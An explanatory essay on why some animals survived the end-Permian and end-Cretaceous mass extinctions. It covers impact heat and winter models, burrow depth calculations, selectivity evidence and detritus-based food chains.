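# Selective survival in past mass extinctions, and whether refuges of the same kind could save humans

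## Two mass extinctions and what counts as a refuge

A mass extinction is a geologically short interval in which a large share of the world's species dies out. Palaeontologists usually count five in the past 540 million years, although Benton and Harper (2009) note that a stricter statistical survey leaves only three. The end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions appear on both lists. Volcanic greenhouse gases drove the end-Permian extinction, the largest known, about 252 million years ago. The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, followed the impact of an asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres wide at Chicxulub, in what is now Mexico, and killed every dinosaur except some of the birds.

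Some animals and plants survived each extinction while most other species died out. Biologists have attributed their survival to shelter, lasting food supplies, low energy needs, tolerance of bad conditions, living in a fortunate region, and luck. People who plan for human survival try to copy some of these factors, for example with a stocked bunker or a refuge on a remote island. How much each factor explains depends first on what the survivors had to endure and for how long.

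### Hours of heat, then darkness and cold

The Chicxulub impact threw pulverised rock high above the atmosphere. As the debris fell back, it heated the sky for minutes to hours, though researchers dispute how much of the heat reached the ground. Dust, soot and sulfur gases then spread around the globe and blocked the sunlight.

How long the darkness lasted depends on which of these particles blocked most of the light. The Royal Observatory of Belgium's *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise* describes simulations in which fine silicate dust stayed aloft for up to 15 years and stopped photosynthesis for almost two. A related abstract by Claeys, Senel and colleagues (2024), *Fine silicate dust from Chicxulub crater excavation shuts down photosynthesis*, reports that photosynthesis first returned to its old level about 1.7 years after the impact, in the southern summer. In the simulations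 behind *Causes and Climatic Consequences of the Impact Winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (2020), only soot from vast fires could keep light too low for photosynthesis for many months. Physics Today's *The dust that may have killed the dinosaurs* (2023), by contrast, reports that only dust could have done so for two years. These accounts disagree about the particle but give fairly similar durations. In the simulations in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, however, enough light remained for photosynthesis on land and in the sea down to about 50 metres. If that is correct, land plants faced cold and dim light, but not darkness.

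There is less disagreement about the cold. Brugger, Feulner and Petri (2017), in *Baby, it's cold outside*, simulated the haze of sulfur droplets. In their mildest run, where the droplets remained in the upper atmosphere for about two years, the average surface air temperature fell by 27 °C and stayed below freezing for three years. In the harshest, it fell by 34 °C and stayed below freezing for 16 years. Sunlight at the surface dropped to little more than 1% of normal and took 6 to 20 years to recover fully, while temperature took more than 30. The researchers doubted the harsher runs because life in the sea seems to have recovered too quickly to fit them. Even in the mildest run, the average temperature fell from 15 °C to −32 °C over land and from 21 °C to about 6 °C at the sea surface. The researchers warn that their model may exaggerate the cooling on land.

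Ying, Monteiro and colleagues, in *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, used a different ocean model and found that the sea surface cooled from 26.4 °C to 12.3 °C within three years and warmed back over about 30. A newer paper, *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, estimates that 67 billion tonnes of sulfur were released, give or take 39, roughly a fifth of earlier numerical estimates, and suggests a milder winter. But Brugger and colleagues had assumed 100 billion tonnes, which is within that margin of error, and the earlier work they relied on found that sulfur beyond about 30 billion tonnes adds no further dimming.

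All of these year-by-year figures come from simulations. Sea-floor mud builds up so slowly that most chemical measurements average over several thousand years, as Ying and colleagues point out, so a two-year darkness doesn't show up in them. One check on the simulations comes from rock in the crater, which preserves fine material from the asteroid that seems to have settled in under 20 years. In Ying and colleagues' model, primary production in the sea (the making of new organic matter, mostly by photosynthesis) fell by 99.5% and then rebounded within years once the light returned. Most of the species that had depended on it still went extinct.

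### Thousands of years of warming

The end-Permian extinction happened on a different timescale. Stanford University's *Researchers confirm cause of Earth's biggest mass extinction*, an account of work by Jose Andres Marquez, Erik Sperling and colleagues, reports warming of 8 to 12 °C over thousands of years, after eruptions released enormous quantities of carbon dioxide and methane. The oceans lost oxygen as they warmed, because warm water holds less of it. Most sea animals also need more oxygen when they are warm, so the heat made the shortage worse.

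Heat returned in further pulses during the Early Triassic, the roughly five million years after the main die-off. The palaeontologist David Raup (1995) notes in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution* that fossil communities can stay impoverished for 5 to 10 million years after a mass extinction, often with one or two species dominating, and that the longest such interval followed the end-Permian extinction. Geologists have found no coal from about a third of the Triassic period.

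Because the two extinctions differed in duration, they required different kinds of survival. A long-lived reptile could in principle hatch before the Chicxulub impact and die after the light returned, and a buried seed could stay dormant until conditions improved. But no animal lives through thousands of years of warming, so whatever survived the end-Permian extinction had to feed and breed for many generations, either in the altered world or in some part of it that had changed less.

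### How the losses are counted

The usual estimates are that about 75% of species died in the end-Cretaceous extinction, and about 96% of marine species and 70% of land animals in the end-Permian. Nobody has counted species directly across either boundary, because the fossil record is too thin. Raup estimates that between less than 1% and a few percent of all past species have a known fossil. Of the 336 dinosaur species that specialists then accepted as valid, half were each known from a single specimen.

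Palaeontologists therefore work mostly with genera and families, the larger groups into which biologists sort species. They record when each group first and last appears, calculate the share that never appears above the boundary, and use a statistical model to estimate the share of species lost. A genus dies out only when all its species do, so the share of species lost has to be larger than the share of genera lost. Suppose every genus has four species and each species has a 96% chance of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that all four die out is 0.96⁴, or about 85%. The same calculation in reverse converts an 85% loss of genera into a 96% loss of species.

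This kind of conversion is weak because it assumes that species die out independently. If the species of a genus share a weakness, they tend to die together, and an 85% loss of genera may mean little more than an 85% loss of species. There is good evidence that some genera survived or died out as units, and where they did, the conversion overstates the loss of species. The 96% figure is best read as the top of a range. The marine figures also describe mainly animals with hard shells and skeletons, and the land figure rests on a much poorer fossil record. These limits don't cast doubt on the scale of either extinction.

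### Selectivity as evidence of the cause of death

Selectivity is the degree to which a trait or location changes a group's odds of surviving an extinction. A tabulation by William Clemens, which Raup uses, shows how palaeontologists detect it. It covers 117 genera of mammals, amphibians, reptiles and fish from the last part of the Cretaceous in western North America. Fifty (43%) died out at or near the end of the period, including all 22 dinosaur genera. If every genus had faced the same 43% risk, the chance of all 22 dinosaur genera dying out would have been less than one in a hundred million. Something about dinosaurs, or about how and where they lived, made them more likely to die out.

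The same table gives little support to the familiar story that mammals were especially resilient. They lost 8 of 24 genera, or 33%, while the remaining amphibians, fish and other reptiles lost 20 of 71, or 28%. Mammals in these rocks did no better than turtles and fish, and the samples are too small to show any difference. In western North America, the complete loss of the dinosaurs needs explaining more than any special resilience in mammals.

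Selectivity is evidence of the kill mechanism, which is the immediate cause of death, such as heat, starvation or lack of oxygen, rather than the event that set it off. A layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal common in asteroids, is good evidence of an impact, but it doesn't show whether a given animal burned, froze or starved. The list of victims can help show this, because each cause of death should affect a different set of animals. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, call selectivity the most direct evidence of the proximate killers. In the end-Permian seas, the heaviest losses were among animals with thick chalky shells and simple breathing and circulation, as one would expect from hot, acidified, oxygen-poor water. At the end of the Cretaceous, by contrast, the groups that biologists think are most sensitive to acid were more likely to survive.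 Geography can also help identify the cause of death. Sea urchins, for example, suffered worse extinction near the Chicxulub crater than far from it.

This inference has limits that apply to nearly every claim about why a particular animal survived. Jablonski (2005) notes in *Mass extinctions and macroevolution* that among the four-limbed animals of the end-Cretaceous, modest size, fresh water, large populations, wide ranges and food chains based on detritus (dead organic matter) tend to go together. If a survivor had all five, we can't tell from its survival alone which one saved it. Animals also die because their prey has died, and Payne and colleagues regard separating these secondary deaths from direct ones as an unsolved problem. They also caution that many quiet intervals show the same selectivity as their end-Permian example, often about as strong, once researchers allow for whether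 animals lived on the sea floor or in open water. Researchers can therefore learn about a catastrophe from a pattern of survival only where it differs from the pattern before.

### Raup's three modes of extinction

Raup sorted extinctions into three modes. In the random one, which he called a "field of bullets", a species' traits don't affect whether it survives. *The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity) following rapid extinction* gives the formal version, in which every species survives with the same probability *s*, independently of the others. A looser version lets the probability differ between species but keeps the independence.

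In the mode Raup called "fair game", extinction is selective, and the species that die are those that were already worse at competing or at coping with their surroundings. This was Darwin's view. But people tend to infer that the victims were inferior from the fact that they died. Raup found little independent evidence that they were, and had already suggested in *Extinction* (Raup, 1981) that most extinction might be non-selective.

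"Wanton extinction" is selective too, but by rules unrelated to ordinary fitness. A trait that made no difference for millions of years, or that evolved for some other purpose, suddenly determines which species survive. Raup reasoned that a species that has lasted millions of years can already withstand every stress that recurs often enough for natural selection to act on, so something rarer must kill it. The survivors will be the species that happen to be equipped for a stress their ancestors never faced.

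Jablonski's data on bivalves, the group that includes clams, offer a good test of whether the rules of survival change in mass extinctions. Over the 140 million years before the end-Cretaceous extinction, genera that lived buried in the sea floor, such as cockles, lasted longer than those that lived on its surface, such as scallops, with median durations about 50% apart. In the end-Permian, end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions, the two kinds died out at statistically indistinguishable rates, although he describes the end-Permian analysis as very preliminary.

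Pure chance does not fit the record well either. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events* reports that extinction patterns are often strongly selective and rarely consistent with a "field of bullets", in which species die out at random. Polly (2023), in *Extinction and morphospace occupation*, cites Gregory Wilson's work on end-Cretaceous mammals, which found that larger meat-eaters and specialised plant-eaters were more likely to die out. This suggests that food supplies collapsed. Polly also explains that a selective extinction can look random if researchers measure a trait that did not affect survival. If species died out because they could not tolerate heat, for example, the losses could be scattered across every shell shape, so a failure to find selectivity is weak evidence that survival was a matter of luck.

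The wanton mode seems the best general description of these two extinctions, though a good deal of chance was also involved. Jablonski stresses that the traits that help a species survive a mass extinction are unrelated to everyday success, not opposed to it, so some everyday adaptations will turn out useful by accident. How well a species was doing beforehand is a poor guide to whether it will survive. A better guide is whether it has the particular feature needed to survive that disaster, but usually nobody can identify that feature in advance.

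### What a refuge is

A refuge, or refugium, is a place where a population persists while conditions elsewhere become lethal. A refuge protects only the organisms living there, whereas a protective trait goes wherever the organism goes. For example, a snail that tolerates warm, stale water can survive on any coast where conditions are no worse than that. Raup makes a similar distinction when he discusses why the recent ice ages caused so few complete extinctions. He suggests that most species could tolerate the change, had populations in refugia, or could migrate to somewhere better.

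A wide range makes a species more likely to have a refuge, but is not a refuge itself. A species spread over many coasts is more likely to have a population somewhere survivable. Survival is attributed to luck when the survivors and victims did not differ in where they lived or how their bodies were built.

In principle, these explanations predict different patterns. If a place protected the survivors, species with quite different builds should survive there while their close relatives elsewhere die. If a trait protected them, the survivors should share that trait and occur in many places. Real cases mix the two. A burrow, for example, is a place, but it shelters only animals that can dig one or will move into another animal's.

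A refuge also protects against some dangers and not others. Raup's *Extinction*, a later magazine article with the same title as his 1981 paper, describes the heath hen, a North American bird once common from Maine to Virginia. By 1870 hunting had reduced it to a single island, Martha's Vineyard. In 1908 conservationists set aside 1,600 acres there for the last fifty birds, and by 1915 there were about two thousand. Then, in 1916, a fire destroyed much of the breeding ground, a hard winter followed, goshawks arrived in large numbers, and domestic turkeys passed on a disease. The heath hen was extinct within two decades. The island had protected the birds well from hunters, but having the whole population in one small area left it vulnerable to several misfortunes striking there at once.

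### What would show that a refuge existed

The classic evidence for refuges comes from Lazarus taxa, groups that vanish from the fossil record, often at a mass extinction, and reappear in much younger rocks. (A taxon is any named group, such as a species, genus or family.) The Early Triassic has many of them. Raup observes that whole phyla and classes, the largest divisions of the animal kingdom, are missing from its fossil assemblages, although later fossils prove that they survived. Their members must have been living somewhere in the meantime, and a refuge that nobody has yet found is an obvious candidate.

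But the gap may reflect only poor preservation. Jablonski describes periods of recovery after mass extinctions as notorious for coinciding with poor sampling. Rocks of the right age and kind may be scarce, or the animals may have survived across their whole former range in numbers too low to leave fossils that anyone has found. A later species may also have evolved a close resemblance to the lost one and been mistaken for it. Once that is ruled out, a Lazarus taxon proves survival but not a refuge, because low numbers everywhere would leave the same gap as a healthy population in one small area.

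The best way to tell those apart would be to find fossils of the missing group from within the gap in one region, but not in equally well-sampled rocks of the same age and habitat elsewhere. Independent evidence that the region stayed tolerable would also help, and climate models can now supply some. *Climatic niche conservatism shapes the macroevolution, extinction, and survivorship of crocodile-line archosaurs* simulated the impact winter and assessed where conditions still suited the relatives of crocodiles. Maps of such conditions show where a refuge could have been, but only fossils can show that anything lived there.

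### Individuals, species and lineages

"Survived" can refer to an individual, a species or a lineage, and discussions of extinction are often imprecise because they confuse the three. An individual survives by staying alive until conditions improve. A species survives if enough individuals remain close enough together to keep reproducing. A lineage is an ancestor and all its descendants, often thousands of species, and it survives if even one of them does.

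That makes lineages with many species very unlikely to die out by chance. If we take the end-Permian figure at face value, and each species independently has a 4% chance of surviving, a lineage of 10 species has about a one in three chance that at least one survives. For a lineage of 100 species, the chance is about 98%. Brachiopods, shelled animals that look like clams but are not closely related to them, fit this pattern. They dominated the sea floor before the end-Permian extinction, which killed nearly all of their species. About 400 species are alive today, according to Stanford University, compared with some 10,000 to 15,000 species of bivalve.

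By the same calculation, large lineages would almost never disappear if survival depended on chance alone, yet some did. Ammonites, coiled-shelled swimming relatives of squid, had thousands of coexisting species at their height but left no descendants after the end-Cretaceous extinction. Raup took such losses as a sign that the members of a group shared some fatal weakness.

Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions*, tested a version of this in an experiment with self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete for resources. When the researchers killed all but 36 of 3,600 programs at random, the oldest branches of the family tree survived about as well as in populations left alone. When they spared only 4, just under half the populations still traced back to their original common ancestor by the end of the runs.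 Long scarcity had a larger effect. After the researchers cut the supply of resources a hundredfold for an extended period, about 60% of the populations descended entirely from a single ancestor that had arisen during or after the shortage. These programs have no sexes and no geography, so they had no refuges, and the percentages do not carry over to animals. The ordering is still suggestive, since the long shortage eliminated old lineages that sudden random killing had mostly spared.

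A fossil group can count as a survivor even if only one or two of its hundreds of species lived. Because humans are a single species, the relevant odds are those that each species in the group faced.

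## Burrows and water as shelter

The heat that followed the Chicxulub impact was the briefest of its dangers, and simple shelter should have worked best against it. Robertson, McKenna and colleagues argued in *Survival in the first hours of the Cenozoic* (2004) that heat radiating from the sky killed the land animals that were not underground, in water or inside a natural cavity. They called shelter necessary but not sufficient, because sheltered animals still had to survive the darkness and cold that followed.

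### How the sky heated the ground

The impact vaporised rock and threw it above the atmosphere, where much of it condensed into droplets called spherules, about a quarter of a millimetre across. These fell back at several kilometres a second, and air resistance turned their motion into heat some 70 km up. Robertson and colleagues took their figures from a 1990 calculation by the planetary scientist Jay Melosh and others. It estimated that the atmosphere above each square metre of the Earth received 130 to 500 million joules, and that the ground received about 10 kilowatts per square metre for one to several hours. Heat at that rate is about seven times as strong as overhead sunlight, and Melosh compared it to an oven set to broil. The two estimates are consistent, since half of the energy, radiated downward, could supply 10 kilowatts for roughly two to seven hours.

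Away from fires, the air would have warmed by only about 10 °C, because it lets most of this radiation through. Animals could have breathed it, but the heat their skin absorbed would have killed them. The radiation came from the whole sky, so a gully or a lone tree would have given little cover. Even at the foot of a high cliff, an animal would have received more than half the dose it would have received in the open.

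Water shielded animals well from the heat. It absorbs infrared in its top few micrometres, and most of the energy goes into evaporating that surface layer. An hour at 10 kilowatts per square metre evaporates only about 1.5 centimetres of water, so any reasonably deep pond would have outlasted the pulse. Fish could stay down throughout, and turtles and crocodiles needed to surface only occasionally. But most diving birds surface every minute or so, and their feathers shed water, so the heat would soon have singed them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that small mammals could have moved in and out of the water, protected by a film of water in their fur.

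### Who lived and who died

Robertson and colleagues listed the land and freshwater vertebrates that survived and those that did not, and gave a reason for each fate where they could. The main entries are these:

| Group | Fate | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and amphibians | Survived | Water, burrows |
| Turtles | Nearly all aquatic lineages survived | Water, burrows; the few losses unexplained |
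| Crocodilians | Five of six species in Montana survived | Water, burrows; the one loss unexplained |
| Lizards | Some survived; most North American teiids (one lizard family) died out | Burrows, wood, rocks; losses unexplained |
| Modern birds | Survived | Diving, marshes, burrows, tree holes |
| Archaic birds | Died out | Unknown |
| Multituberculates (rodent-like mammals) | Survived | Probable sheltering |
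| Marsupials and placentals | Some survived; most North American marsupials died out | Small size, possible burrowing; losses unexplained |
| Pterosaurs (flying reptiles) | Died out | No shelter |
| Dinosaurs other than birds | Died out | No shelter, except perhaps the smallest; loss of plant food |

The broad pattern of survival fits the idea that burrows and water sheltered animals. All the surviving vertebrates that could not shelter in water were fairly small, and Robertson and colleagues knew of no evidence that the last pterosaurs or non-bird dinosaurs could dig, swim or dive.

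The details are less persuasive. Of the seven entries in the list of victims, five give the reason as "unknown". The researchers attribute the other two extinctions, of the pterosaurs and the dinosaurs, to lack of shelter, and add the collapse of plant growth as a second cause for the dinosaurs. They infer much of the survivors' sheltering from living relatives, and propose that every survivor of the first hours sheltered, including groups whose habits are unknown. They also argue that small victims don't contradict the idea, because cold or hunger could have killed those animals later. That is fair, but it leaves few observations that could refute the idea. The clearest would be a large, exposed land animal that survived.

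Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that two groups of birds fit the shelter explanation poorly. The hesperornithiforms were specialised divers and should have had a good chance of surviving, yet they seem to have died out. The ancestors of pheasants and turkeys survived, although even the smallest quail alive today are not known for burrowing or swimming. Fresh water offered both protection from heat and food that depended less on living plants, so we can't tell from the survival of turtles which of these mattered.

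### How strong the heat was

The argument depends on how much heat reached the ground, and later work first lowered the estimate and then raised it. In a doctoral thesis, Goldin (2008) simulated the spherules' fall through the air and found that they would have blocked part of their own heat, because they slowed and accumulated in a band about 70 km up, between the ground and the hotter spherules still arriving above. Heat at the surface peaked at 6 kilowatts per square metre and exceeded normal sunlight for only about 25 minutes. Even 25 minutes at that peak would have delivered only a quarter of the heat of one hour at 10 kilowatts. Goldin published the self-shielding result in 2009 with Melosh, who had supervised the thesis and led the 1990 calculation. In *Dinosaur-Killing Firestorm Theory Questioned*, a news report on the work, Goldin said a person on the ground would have felt as if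 under a broiler but would not have burned up instantly.

The heat was probably uneven as well. *K-Pg Wildfires* (Morgan, Artemieva and colleagues, 2013) modelled an asteroid arriving at a slant. In the model, the heat pulse was strongest near the crater in the direction of travel, and weaker but longer farther away. Too little debris fell behind the asteroid's path to ignite even the most flammable plants. If the model is right, animals in some regions may have needed much less shelter, or none.

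Hadden, Belcher and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental assessment of the ignition of forest fuels*, then reproduced several of these modelled pulses in the laboratory with four programmable halogen lamps. They tested five fuels: dry pine litter, dry oak litter, dry sticks from two kinds of tree, and live pine needles. They chose severe cases, with clear skies and the direction that received most heat. The short, intense pulse for the site nearest the crater set dry litter alight within a minute. Live needles lost between a third and a half of their mass under four of the five pulses but did not catch fire. The fifth pulse, which represented a site 7,000 to 8,000 km away, lasted about six minutes. It ignited the live needles after roughly three minutes and made the sticks smoulder. Duration therefore mattered as well as peak strength. The live needles were only about 16% water, and moister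 foliage would have been harder to light.

Fossils from western North America are consistent with the tests. Boundary rock from the region holds on average 225 charred plant fragments per cubic centimetre and nearly 49,000 uncharred ones. At one site in Wyoming, pollen grains are still clumped together as they are inside a flower. A fire in the treetops would probably have destroyed these clumps. Plant losses also don't match the modelled heat. Hadden and colleagues cite estimates of 75% extinction in southern North America and 24% farther north, although in the model the southern sites received less total heat than places at middle distances. They concluded that heat alone could not have driven plants extinct, since many regrow from buried stems or seeds. Wetland plants survived better than those on drier ground.

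These results weaken the case for a worldwide forest fire more than the case for the sheltering hypothesis. Radiation too weak to ignite a tree can still kill an exposed animal, and Robertson and colleagues treated the fires mainly as evidence of how strong the radiation was. Goldin also thought harm to living things was likely even without global fires.

The direct evidence of fire is hard to interpret. Other researchers had found only about a tenth of the normal amount of charcoal in boundary clay at six North American sites. Robertson and colleagues at first suggested that an unusually hot fire had destroyed it. In a later reply, summarised in *Global fires after the asteroid impact probably caused the K-Pg extinction* (2013), Robertson and others argue instead that the shortage reflects changes in how fast sediment built up, and that after correcting for this, the layer contains more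 charcoal than normal.

There is perhaps too much soot to have come from forest fires. Robertson and colleagues quote an estimate equal to about 10% of the carbon in all present-day vegetation above ground, but modern forest fires turn at most 2% of what they burn into soot. At that rate, the fires would have had to burn about five times today's vegetation. Oil in the rocks at the impact site could also have burned and added some soot, though Robertson calculated in a later reply that the site could have supplied far too little.

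The newest calculation, published in July 2026 by Brandon Johnson, Alexandria Johnson and colleagues, restores much of the heat by adding a layer of fine dust, which came from rock vapour that never condensed into spherules. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), which publishes the journal, describes the study in *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs' world on fire* (2026). In their calculation, the dust kept heat from escaping to space and sent it down, making the heat at the surface 3.5 times stronger than with spherules alone. Goldin had already warned in 2008 that very fine dust might do this. According to Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth*, exposed animals would have received 17 times the dose that is certain to kill a human, and grass and pine needles would have caught fire. Robertson is one of the study's four authors,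 so it is not a wholly independent check on the hypothesis.

Researchers have found such dust at the Tanis site in North Dakota and in the Raton Basin of Colorado and New Mexico, according to the news report *Dinosaur-killing asteroid may have caused firestorms*. It is less certain that enough vapour spread around the whole planet. In Physics World's *'Lid' of asteroid dust smothered and burned the dinosaurs, say scientists*, Brandon Johnson said that three-dimensional simulations should test this. The palaeontologist Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza, who was not involved in the study, cautioned in AGU's account that a record of global fires may eventually turn up but nobody has found one yet. The best evidence of fire comes from North America, relatively close to the crater.

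In *Using an Earth System Model to Evaluate Kill Mechanisms*, Tabor, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a separate simulation that matched the evidence for widespread fires soon after the impact. They took this match as further support for a strong heat pulse, which may have been the main cause of extinction on land. The support is indirect, since the fire evidence is itself patchy. It now looks more likely than not that the heat was deadly over large parts of the world, though this has not been proven everywhere.

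### How deep a burrow had to be

Soil stops infrared radiation in its top millimetre or so, and below that heat can travel only by conduction. If the surface suddenly becomes hotter and stays that way, the standard formula is:

warming at depth = surface warming × erfc[depth / (2√(κt))]

Here *t* is the time since the heating began, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast a temperature change spreads through a material. For ordinary soil κ is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. The complementary error function, erfc, falls from 1 at the surface towards 0 far below it. Bare ground that absorbed 10 kilowatts per square metre and radiated it all away would settle at about 375 °C, roughly 350 °C above normal.

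After one hour, 2√(κt) is 8.5 cm. At a depth of 10 cm, erfc(1.18) is about 0.095, so the warming is 33 °C. At 20 cm, erfc(2.36) is about 0.0009, so the warming is only 0.3 °C.

But heat keeps sinking into the soil after the sky cools. If the surface returned to its old temperature at the end of that hour, the soil 10 cm down would keep warming for about another half hour, peaking about 54 °C above normal. At 20 cm the peak would be about 14 °C above normal, some three hours after the pulse, and at half a metre it would be about 2 °C, a day later. An animal 10 cm down would probably have died, while one at half a metre would hardly have felt the heat. Moist soil would have given better protection, because it can't get much hotter than boiling point until it dries out.

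Robertson and colleagues were more generous, concluding that any burrow deeper than 10 cm gave adequate shelter. They assumed an even hotter surface, about 700 °C above normal, and calculated that the soil at 10 cm would take 2 to 20 hours to warm by one degree. With the usual value for soil, the formula gives 16 minutes.

The error probably comes from the thermal conductivity printed in the paper, 0.0024 to 0.024 watts per metre per kelvin. The upper figure is about that of still air, and the whole range is about a hundred times too low for soil. The range would be about right in watts per *centimetre* per kelvin, so the units are probably wrong. A units error can't be the whole explanation, because the printed values would give about 6 to 60 hours, not 2 to 20.

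The error changes how deep a burrow had to be, but the case for burrows as shelter still holds. Robertson and colleagues quote a fire textbook that describes rodents surviving ordinary fires well in nests several feet down. The disputed strength of the heat pulse matters less here than one might expect, because a stronger pulse would only require a somewhat deeper burrow. Under Goldin's weaker pulse, soil at 20 cm would have warmed by at most about 5 °C.

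Duration matters much more. A temperature change at the surface reaches a depth of about √(κt) at roughly half its full strength, where κ is the ground's thermal diffusivity and t is how long the change has lasted. That depth is 4 cm after an hour, 4 m after a year and 40 m after a century. The change has to last four times as long to reach twice as deep.

Soil can therefore protect animals from a brief change in temperature but not a lasting one. Robertson and colleagues note that burrowing protects against cold as well as heat, which is true for a cold night or the first week or two of a freeze. But in the mildest simulation by Brugger and colleagues, the average surface temperature stayed below freezing for three years. After three years of steady cold, a burrow one metre down would have cooled by more than 90% as much as the surface, ignoring snow cover and the heat that water releases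 as it freezes. By then, small animals must have survived mainly through something other than the soil's protection, such as body heat, stored food or torpor.

### Mammals on the ground and in the trees

If shelter at ground level mattered, animals that lived in trees should have fared worse. Hughes, Berv and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Ecological selectivity and the evolution of mammalian substrate preference across the K–Pg boundary*, using living mammals because good mammal skeletons from around the extinction are very rare. They sorted 164 lineages by whether the animals nest or rest in trees always, often or hardly ever. They then used statistical models and two alternative family trees to infer the ancestors' habits.

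In the models, most of the lineages that crossed the boundary were ground-living or only partly tree-living. Lineages moved into the trees another 10 or 11 times after forests had recovered. The main exception was the line leading to primates and their close relatives, which may have lived in trees throughout. *Purgatorius*, an early relative of primates with a body suited to climbing, appears in the fossil record by about 100,000 years after the extinction. Marsupials may be a second exception, but the evidence for this was weaker when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the family tree.

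The dating is a serious weakness, because if the primate group arose after the extinction, its ancestors may have moved into the trees only afterward, and there would be no exception to explain. The method also starts from survivors, so it can't show what share of the tree-dwellers died. An animal that did not live in trees was not necessarily a burrower, either. For example, the researchers put most bats in the ground-living category because so many roost in caves.

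If tree-dwellers did fare worse, heat may not have been the reason. Hughes and colleagues emphasise the loss of forests, which would have left tree-dwellers without homes or food long after the heat had passed. Multituberculates provide better evidence for burrowing. Their most complete skeletons from before the extinction belong to animals that lived on the ground or dug, so the habit, at least, doesn't have to be inferred from the group's survival.

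### Burrows from the end-Permian extinction

*Dwelling in the Dead Zone* (McLoughlin, Mays and colleagues, 2020) describes a distinctive type of burrow from the Sydney Basin in eastern Australia. The burrows lie in rock just above the end-Permian extinction level and cut down through it. A burrow must be younger than the layer it cuts, so animals were digging there after the collapse. The surrounding rock contains almost no plant remains except fragments of wood and charcoal. No skeleton identifies the diggers, but similar burrows elsewhere contain the remains of small cynodonts, the group from which mammals later evolved.

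McLoughlin and colleagues think digging gave these animals an advantage. They also suggest that the basin's maritime climate and high latitude, then about 65 to 75° south, may have made it a refuge from lethal heat nearer the equator. An abstract catalogued alongside *Dwelling in the Dead Zone* reports that the region was about 10 to 14 °C warmer in the earliest Triassic than shortly before the extinction, but dried out only gradually. The animals may have survived because they dug, because of where they lived, or both.

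The Karoo Basin of South Africa was drier and farther from the pole, and has many more fossils. Smith and Botha (2005), in *The recovery of terrestrial vertebrate diversity in the South African Karoo Basin*, found that nine of 13 kinds of land vertebrate disappeared there over about 300,000 years. Three of the four survivors were gone about 160,000 years later. The fourth was *Lystrosaurus*, a tusked plant-eater distantly related to mammals, which makes up to 95% of the fossils in some later rocks. Groenewald, in *Burrow casts from the Lystrosaurus-Procolophon Assemblage-zone*, described five types of burrow from these rocks, preserved as casts after mud or sand filled them. Some held remains of *Lystrosaurus* or of a small reptile, *Procolophon*, and Groenewald suggested that digging helped animals survive harsh climates.

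By the formula above, a warming that lasted thousands of years would have reached more than 100 m underground, so no burrow could have kept it out. But a burrow half a metre deep removes nearly all of the temperature difference between day and night, so an animal inside it would have escaped the hottest afternoons. This would have helped only while the average temperature stayed tolerable and the animal could still find food and water outside.

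A skeleton in a burrow does not prove that the animal dug it. *A burrow cast with Lystrosaurus skeletal remains from the Lower Triassic of South Africa* (Modesto and Botha-Brink, 2010) describes a cast that held the scattered bones of a young *Lystrosaurus*, with much of the skeleton missing. The tunnel was at least 30 cm wide and the skull at most 10 cm, yet most animals dig tunnels only as large as they need. Modesto and Botha-Brink concluded that the burrow was more likely the den of a predator, perhaps *Moschorhinus*, and that the young animal was its prey. Better evidence of digging came from *Burrowing in Lystrosaurus* (Botha-Brink, 2017), which reported a skeleton with its bones still joined and signs that this animal had made the burrow itself.

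Even an animal that certainly dug burrows may have survived for another reason. Smith and Botha warn that the Early Triassic rocks of the Karoo mostly preserve animals that died in droughts, which probably makes burrowing and semi-aquatic animals look more common than they were. Therapsids, the larger group that includes both *Lystrosaurus* and the cynodonts, were also already burrowing in the Permian, as Smith (1987) described in *Helical burrow casts of therapsid origin from the Beaufort Group*. It is therefore more useful to compare Permian animals that dug with similar ones from the same region that did not. If the diggers survived more often, after allowing for how easily each kind fossilises, burrowing probably helped. The Karoo survivors are too few to settle the question. *Moschorhinus*, the predator that may have dug the den, survived the main extinction but was among the three that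 died out about 160,000 years later.

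## Food supplies that outlasted the darkness

An animal that survived the heat still had to find food during months or years of darkness. In nearly every food chain, plants and algae capture energy by photosynthesis, and that energy passes to plant-eaters and then to predators. Without light, photosynthesis stops, and animals have to live on food that already exists.

The open sea stores very little food. Its main producers are phytoplankton, microscopic drifting algae that live for only days, and grazing animals eat them almost as fast as they multiply. Robertson, Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *K‐Pg extinction patterns in marine and freshwater environments*, argue that life in water depends much more on each day's photosynthesis than life on land does. A forest holds many years of growth as wood, roots, seeds and fallen leaves. Most animals can't digest the toughest of this material, but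 fungi, bacteria, worms and some insects can, and other animals eat them. This detritus-based food chain can continue for a while after the plants have died.

Sheehan and Hansen (1986), in *Detritus feeding as a buffer to extinction*, proposed that differences in food chains explain much of the pattern of survival. The main victims were dinosaurs, open-water animals, and sea-floor animals that filter food from the water, all of which belonged to food chains tied directly to living plants or algae. Losses were lighter among animals whose food chains were based on dead plant material (detritus): sea-floor scavengers, sea-floor deposit feeders (which swallow mud and digest the organic matter in it), small insect-eating mammals, and stream animals. Sheehan and Hansen assumed that photosynthesis stopped for several months and argued that there was enough detritus to last that long.

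### How long a store lasts

If a store of food *S* receives no new supplies and animals eat it at a steady rate *c*, it lasts for a time *S*/*c*. For example, if a pond holds 600 kg of edible detritus and its animals eat 1 kg a day, the food lasts 600 days. In the dust simulations described earlier, photosynthesis took about 1.7 years, or 620 days, to return to its old level. If nothing edible grew before then, the animals would have no food for about the last three weeks.

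Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that result. If streams wash in another quarter of a kilogram a day, the store shrinks by only 0.75 kg a day and lasts 800 days. If half the animals die at the start, the rest have food for 1,200 days. Heavy mortality can therefore help a species survive if enough individuals remain to breed. Robertson says in Scientific American's *Dinosaur-Killing Comet Didn't Wipe Out Freshwater Species* that a species needs only a few survivors, citing the small number of rabbits whose descendants overran Australia.

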